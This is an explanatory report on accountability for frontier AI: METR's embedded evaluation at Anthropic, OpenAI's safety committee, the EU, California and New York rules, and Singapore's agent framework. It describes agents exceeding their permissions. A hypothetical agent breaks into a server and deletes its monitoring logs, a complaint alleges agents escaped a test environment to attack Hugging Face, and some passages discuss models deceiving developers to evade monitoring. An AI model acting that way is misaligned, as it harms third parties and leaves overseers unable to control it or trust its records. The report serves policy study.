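METR had far more access for two documents it published on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported, more broadly, that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

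Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

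METR limited the damage from Anthropic's redactions by negotiating the right to disclose that they existed and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing.

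The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. But it found that the report understated the acceleration and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double the rate is equivalent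 to multiplying it by 81.

Anthropic wrote this threshold and also judges whether it has been met. It last revised the wording on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Under the revised wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That explanation is reasonable, but an outside opinion is useful because so much depends on how the threshold is interpreted.

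#### What followed

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

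METR may have influenced the announcement, but the timing does not prove it, because an earlier version of the filing already contained a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
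- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is also when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be strongest.

The compulsory outside review has a similar gap. It is required only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, whereas the November announcement was about the pace of research. A strict reader could argue that the company has met its threshold without having a "highly capable" model. The gap made little difference in November because METR was already inside the company, but it could matter if Anthropic ever wanted to avoid a review.

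#### Whether METR is a check on Anthropic

METR could not stop or delay a model, and its influence came from publishing its opinion. The relationship still has several features of accountability, because METR could question Anthropic and pass judgement, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. The obligation to answer is weak, because Anthropic took on most of it voluntarily and can revise the policy that contains it.

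Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

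Later events answer part of this criticism. The October and November reviews were too critical to be the work of a captured reviewer, and Anthropic has improved the terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

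Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Future reports should show whether the narrower redaction rights let METR publish more of its strongest evidence.

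Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. METR's team may see as much as a bank examiner would, but it has no authority behind it. An examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

Independence may be harder to secure with commercial evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm with that much invested in a partnership has more to lose than a nonprofit if it publishes an unwelcome finding. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It also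 states that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". This clarification is useful because a company could otherwise respond to an accident by pointing out that an evaluator had been present.

### A committee that can halt a release

Unlike METR, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The board created the committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when it became an independent body with this power.

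At that stage OpenAI could have withdrawn the power whenever it liked. This changed in October 2025, when the company reorganised its business. OpenAI had begun as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the plan. Several of the commitments that it made to them concern safety:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business.
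- It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings the chair can attend as an observer.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

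The second commitment is unusually clear because it names a committee, gives it control and specifies what happens if its decisions conflict with the safety framework. The committee's independence is less certain. When the agreements took effect, only one of its four members, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. The other three would have been deciding whether to halt products of a company they helped direct.

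It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. When Altman postponed a model in July 2025, he said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, but outsiders could not tell whether the committee had insisted on the delay or played no part in it.

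The committee's power to refuse a safety case may have an effect even when no one sees it used, because executives who expect a weak case to be refused have a reason to improve it before the meeting. But secrecy prevents outsiders from distinguishing such a committee from one that approves everything.

The attorneys general count as an outside forum because they can demand that OpenAI keep its commitments. Their agreements with OpenAI are much clearer about the committee's power than about who would question its members for failing to use it. An attorney general could easily act if OpenAI abolished the committee or excluded its chair from meetings. It would be much harder to show a breach if the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it by honest mistake.

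Unlike METR, the committee can stop a release, but it keeps its reasoning confidential, whereas METR publishes its own. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the committee is the Trust, but the safety policy gives the Trust no general power to refuse a release.

### Why the companies keep the final decision

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's framework has a related clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk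 system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and then announce the change.

Competition is a serious reason not to promise to stop regardless of what others do, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision with the chief executive. An independent committee could also take rivals into account, and Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to do so when marginal risk is a major argument.

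Anthropic also argues that nobody is ready to take over the decision. Its policy describes outside review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it, and some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors. This argument is partly convincing. If METR could veto a release, it would also have to answer for the models it blocked and those it allowed, and no public body currently holds it to account for either. Confidentiality is a less convincing obstacle because METR has already handled the secret evidence.

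Anthropic suggests in its policy that the best long-run solution is probably for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to govern all the relevant developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development.

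*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in his essay. Amodei describes the steps Anthropic has taken so far as voluntary and unilateral. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely; Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

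## The EU code of practice and US state laws for frontier AI

Since 2025 the EU, California and New York have adopted rules for developers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. All three let the developer decide whether its model is safe enough, but require it to explain itself to a public authority. The EU's text also separates the people inside a company who create risks from those who check those risks.

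### The EU code's four roles

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning widespread harm that only the most capable models could cause. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that providers can follow to comply with the Act. They can also comply by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced, also in July, that it would not sign the code.

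The code's safety and security chapter appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter lets each company arrange its responsibilities to suit its own structure, but presumes that a large company has complied if it follows this pattern:

| Role | Task | Who holds it |
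|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helps to assess the risks and monitors how the company handles them | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
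| Assurance | Advises the board on whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The pattern closely follows the "three lines of defence", a model of company governance common in banking. The first line is the managers whose work creates a risk, such as a bank's head of lending. They own the risk because they know the work best, but they have a reason to play it down. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which advises and challenges the managers. Since these staff often help design the safeguards, they are poorly placed to judge whether the safeguards work. Internal auditors, the third line, make that judgement and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors published an influential version of the model in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020.

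The model has a mixed record. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the model seemed to have given banks a false sense of security. The commission found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff. A risk officer at an AI company could have the same difficulty with a head of research whose next AI system will bring in most of the revenue. The code partly addresses this by requiring companies to give the people in each role suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

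### What the four roles leave out

None of the four roles includes the decision to release a model. Under the code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. The company writes the criteria for "acceptable" and chooses who applies them. A board committee could therefore have "systemic risk oversight" without the power to stop a release, much like the investment fund directors whom Cullen and Brennan interviewed. The chief risk officer might also lack that power, even if they can object to a release.

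The code calls these roles "responsibilities" rather than "accountability", which is accurate because the people who hold them answer to others in the company. The outside forum is the Commission's AI Office. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally give the Office a report that justifies accepting the risks, describes who or what influenced the decision, and identifies conditions under which the justification would fail. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months.

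For the first year, the AI Office could receive these explanations but not enforce the rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, they include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since the code is voluntary, a fine would be for breaching the Act itself.

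The company must therefore answer to the Office, but the code does not require the head of research or the risk officer to appear before the Office. The Office also needs enough experts to question a company's reasoning. Those who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who could tell the Office what a company had left out of its report.

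### Three approaches to loss of control

Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines the last as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to the ordinary meaning of control. It covers an agent that ignores instructions even if engineers can still switch it off, and it would also cover a stop command that fails one time in ten, because the ability to shut down the model must be reliable. But "humans" could mean the developer, its customers or anyone else, so a company could conclude that somebody has control without establishing who.

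California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no definition of loss of control, although one of its reporting duties depends on the phrase. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "control" in three senses:

- An affiliate is a company that controls another, or that shares an owner with it. This is control in the sense of company law.
- A model may evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". This is control over the model.
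- A model may deceive its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". These are risk controls.

A model that slips past a monitoring program has subverted a risk control, but its developer may still be able to shut it down.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold, counting loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The last clause makes the absence of oversight part of the danger, so a developer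 might argue that it doesn't cover an attack if an employee was reading the logs. A court would then have to decide whether that oversight was "meaningful".

Developers must report one kind of incident even if it injures no one, which is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

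New York's legislature originally chose a broader test. Its June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they aligned the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They removed both the more direct test of whether a model had exceeded its instructions and the ban on unsafe releases.

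### Publishing, reporting and penalties

| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million in revenue |
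| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

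The New York penalties are those Hochul's office announced in December 2025. They are lower than the legislature had proposed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

California's and New York's reporting deadlines may start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's deadline is much shorter, but it begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the wording quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Under that wording, a developer that investigated for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could report later in New York than in California.

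Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved.

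In the opening findings of California's SB 53, legislators declare that "greater transparency can also advance accountability". In a statement quoted by Davis Polk, Hochul similarly described the New York law as holding the biggest developers "accountable for their safety and transparency protocols". Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. A false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty in California, so publishing there has more force than reporting voluntarily.

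But the penalties mostly enforce promises that the developer wrote itself. If a company promises to pause training whenever a model escapes a test environment and then carries on, California can penalise it. A rival that promised only to "take appropriate action" would be much harder to penalise for the same conduct. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to the office of the state senator who wrote it. A developer therefore has a legal reason to keep its framework vague, although it must publish the framework, so critics can compare it with others.

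The sums are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The EU could fine a company up to €600 million if its worldwide turnover were €20 billion. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

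New York has the more specialised forum. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes an AI oversight office that will sit within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make and enforce rules. Large developers will help fund the office. In California, the emergency office reviews the reports, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. However, California protects whistleblowers who assess or manage critical safety risks. New York left both this protection and outside audits out of the final Act.

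### A model that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU code and sells models in Europe, California and New York. In early 2027, its engineers are using an unreleased model as a coding agent with permission to edit one project. Over a weekend, the agent uses an engineer's saved password to enter another company's server, copies some test data and deletes the record of this from the developer's monitoring logs. Nobody is hurt, and the engineer finds out on Monday and revokes the agent's access.

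| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told? | The AI Office, by Saturday, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if the deletion shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state, within 72 hours of determining that this is a critical safety incident |
| Who can order a halt? | The developer; the AI Office's power over an unreleased model is uncertain | The developer, or a court under other laws | The developer, or a court under other laws |
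| Who can be penalised? | The developer, for breaching the AI Act | The developer, for failing to report or for breaking its own framework | The developer, for breaching its duties under the Act |

The break-in alone would probably not be reportable in California, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deletion of the record matters more, because it may be an attempt to subvert monitoring. The developer is the first to judge whether the deletion also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of the three texts requires the developer to tell the company that owns the server, although data breach laws might.

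EU powers to withdraw or recall a model depend on its having been on sale, and this model never has been. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but because it is voluntary, it cannot extend the AI Office's legal powers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from an anonymous blog, links to a summary of a Euronews report on this dispute. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied.

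Inside the company, the code would put the head of research in charge of the response, as owner of the risk. That person can probably stop the agent fastest but may also be relying on it to finish a project on time. The engineer who found the problem may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection, because assessing critical risks is not part of their job, but California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

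A real case resembles this example. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general alleges that hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

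The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An attack on computers that injures nobody falls outside most of SB 53's definition of an incident, however many agents take part. The case also shows that a company that monitors its models badly can report an incident long after it happens without missing a deadline, because the deadlines in all three texts start when the developer learns of or identifies the incident.

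### The November 2026 suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

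A court is normally a forum for past conduct, but under California's unfair competition law a judge can also stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. The complaint identifies five such practices, Bot Mutiny reports:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
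- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which helps explain why the nonprofits claim that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work.

If the judge agreed, the court would gain what Busuioc calls prior control, the power to set limits before anyone acts. It would have to decide which future models were too advanced and find someone able to check that the companies had stopped. Past cyberattacks are ordinary evidence for a court, but the claim that future models could destroy humanity rests on forecasts. The executives' warnings show that they took the danger seriously, but not that their research is unlawful.

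The companies might reply that California's legislature considered these risks and chose transparency over a ban. That argument has some weight, but SB 53 expressly adds to developers' duties under other laws. The plaintiffs can also point out that no public body has clear authority to halt development.

According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November. No ruling has been reported since. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes narrower orders sought by other plaintiffs. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending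 in mid-November.

After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and OpenAI could still decide when to resume. Florida's proposal would be easier for a court to manage than a complete ban, because someone else would watch the company. The judge would still have to specify whether that overseer could stop a training run or only report on it.

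## Rules for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by acting on other systems, such as a mailbox or a bank account. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, but almost any business can use an agent. In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind.

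The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May and takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

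### Why agents strain the usual wording

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' foreign suppliers. One night a currency tool returns a wrong exchange rate. The agent uses it to calculate 300 payments and sends them all within ten minutes. The bookkeeper who oversees the agent discovers the error at nine the next morning and switches the agent off.

The firm could truthfully claim that its agent was under human oversight, since the bookkeeper could see what it did and stop it. But the bookkeeper could not do either in time, and switching off the agent would not recover the money. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to prevent every unauthorised action, and that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent "becomes impractical at scale".

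*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues that a human in the loop has no meaningful control if they arrive after the action that matters. The paper uses "oversight" to mean control, the power to stop an action, and "governance" to mean accountability, making an organisation answer for the action. A company that adopted these terms would need to explain them to anyone used to the EU's.

The bookkeeping firm also depends on other companies. One developed the model, another built the agent around it and a third supplied the currency tool. Thompson's problem of many hands therefore extends across several businesses, each with its own records. IMDA advises organisations to settle their suppliers' obligations by contract and to ask for logs of what the agent did. If a supplier cannot provide enough security or information, the organisation should consider an alternative or give the agent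 a narrower task.

### Who is accountable in Singapore's framework

IMDA's main statement on accountability is that an organisation that deploys an agent and "the humans who oversee" it both "remain accountable" for what it does. IMDA does not say who can question them or what consequences they may face. Under the heading "Make humans meaningfully accountable", it asks organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly and design meaningful human oversight. Both are useful, but neither creates a forum in Bovens's sense. IMDA comes closer when it asks organisations to give users enough information "to hold the organisation accountable", though information alone does not give users the power to demand an answer.

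The framework illustrates how an organisation might divide the work:

| Group | Examples of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Decide what agents may be used for, limit their access to data and set up procedures for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Design and test agents, monitor them after launch and teach people to use them |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set security requirements, test for weaknesses and respond to incidents |
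| Users | Attend training, follow the rules and report problems promptly |

None of these responsibilities expressly includes stopping an agent, although a cybersecurity team might stop one when responding to an incident. Elsewhere IMDA asks for "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline", but does not assign them to anyone. An employee who oversees an agent could therefore be accountable for its actions while having authority only to report a fault. The lists are illustrative, so an organisation can add the authority to stop an agent.

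In a case study from the accounting firm PwC, AI agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring appropriate human oversight, a separate technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft. This arrangement is reasonable for drafts because a specialist can reject a bad one. If a bookkeeping firm copied it for agents that make payments, the owner would also need authority to suspend payments without first persuading the technical team.

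IMDA also recommends giving every agent a unique identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". The identity would help an investigator trace an action. But a supervising agent cannot answer to a court or a regulator, so that option provides accountability only if a person or organisation answers for the supervising agent.

### Approvals and limits

The framework is more precise about when a person must approve an action. It suggests checkpoints for:

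- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

At these checkpoints, an action needs the person's approval, so the person can intervene. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. Under that rule, the bookkeeping agent would have waited until morning.

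IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification for both approvals and rejections. This avoids the imbalance in the experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, where participants had to do extra work only when they flagged an error.

Other measures limit what an agent can do without asking. Organisations should give it only the tools and data it needs, and should generally not let users grant it more access than they have themselves. IMDA prefers technical barriers to instructions, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to use a tool but cannot use a tool that the system blocks. The framework calls both these barriers and human approvals "controls". Both are risk controls, but unlike a training course, they also give whoever sets them control in the ordinary sense.

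Dayos, a software company in Singapore, combined approvals and limits when it introduced an agent for internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

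The best part of this method is checking whether review is realistic, since many policies assume that it is. The weak point is that Dayos treats requests for access as fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but if someone has copied confidential files before the next audit, staff cannot undo that.

### How agents affect the people who supervise them

Approvals protect people only if somebody reads the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this less likely, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

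1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests faster than its user can review them.
2. The user gets tired of approving requests and stops examining them closely.
3. Because the agent now does the work, the user gradually loses the skill needed to judge it.
4. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to present confident plans that are easy to skim, so the user examines them even less.

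There is strong evidence, much of it older than AI agents, that people supervise automation poorly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Evidence on agents is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some developers have also described supervising agents as tedious.

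These findings show that people take shortcuts, but not that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of AI and automation to argue that people lose skill. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect on training only as a "potential" feedback loop. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines developers who use software agents, notes that most research on human oversight still concerns conventional AI.

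Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue more convincingly that current agents are hard to supervise than that supervision damages people's abilities. The first claim alone justifies many of their remedies. Developers could group related actions so that a user reviews them together, or ask the user to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and ensure that supervisors do not benefit from approving more actions.

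Asking users for approval less often has its own risks. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but must ask before it runs a command. The user's approval can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. This saves the user many clicks, but the second check depends on software detecting the danger.

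Employers also need to know whether supervisors are still paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. However, a low rejection rate may mean that the supervisor has stopped reading or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the employer plants known errors in the agent's work. A supervisor who misses them has missed real errors, however good the agent normally is. The results would give a regulator much better evidence than the training certificates Bauer criticised.

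Employers could also use the test against the supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. After an accident, a company could produce a list of test errors the supervisor had missed and make the supervisor a moral crumple zone, even if it had assigned that person far too many requests.

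### Oversight set in advance

If people cannot follow every step an agent takes, they can decide beforehand what it may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a philosophical account of this "anticipatory" oversight and contrasts it with "reactive" oversight, in which a person responds to what the agent does.

Their main example is the head of a research group whose agent answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head considers supervising students important and would not have chosen this result, but cannot see the pattern from any single refusal. The head would learn little more by approving every message, and doing so would remove the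 reason for having an agent.

The head should therefore write what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda". It has four parts:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and what takes priority if aims conflict.
- **Boundaries:** which actions, tools, data and people are off limits.
- **Considerations:** values and commitments that should guide the agent when no rule settles the matter, such as the head's duty to students.
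- **Triggers:** when the agent must hand a decision back, for example because a request is unusual or the stakes are high.

The agent then works within this agenda, and the head later reviews its decisions in batches and revises the agenda. For example, after the first week, the head might add that requests for supervision take priority over interviews with journalists.

Baum and colleagues build on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to people's reasons. An agent can respond well to immediate reasons, such as a full diary, and still fail to respond to a longer-term commitment. If the commitment is written down, the agent can follow it and the head can judge the results against it.

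#### Whether this is oversight or control

Much of this is control, despite the name, though inspecting past decisions is oversight. Setting the boundaries resembles what Busuioc calls prior control, and revising them changes what the agent does next.

How much control the agenda provides depends on how the system enforces it. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The human resources director sets in advance which employees' records the agent can use and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks and records anything outside those limits, so the director has firm control over the total without having to watch the payroll run. But the maximum won't stop the agent from overpaying one employee if the total stays below it.

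A written value such as "supervising students is important" has no equivalent barrier, and its effect depends on how the agent interprets it. The head can influence those decisions but has less control over them than the payroll director has over the total. Baum and colleagues recognise this problem and count an agenda as oversight only if some mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

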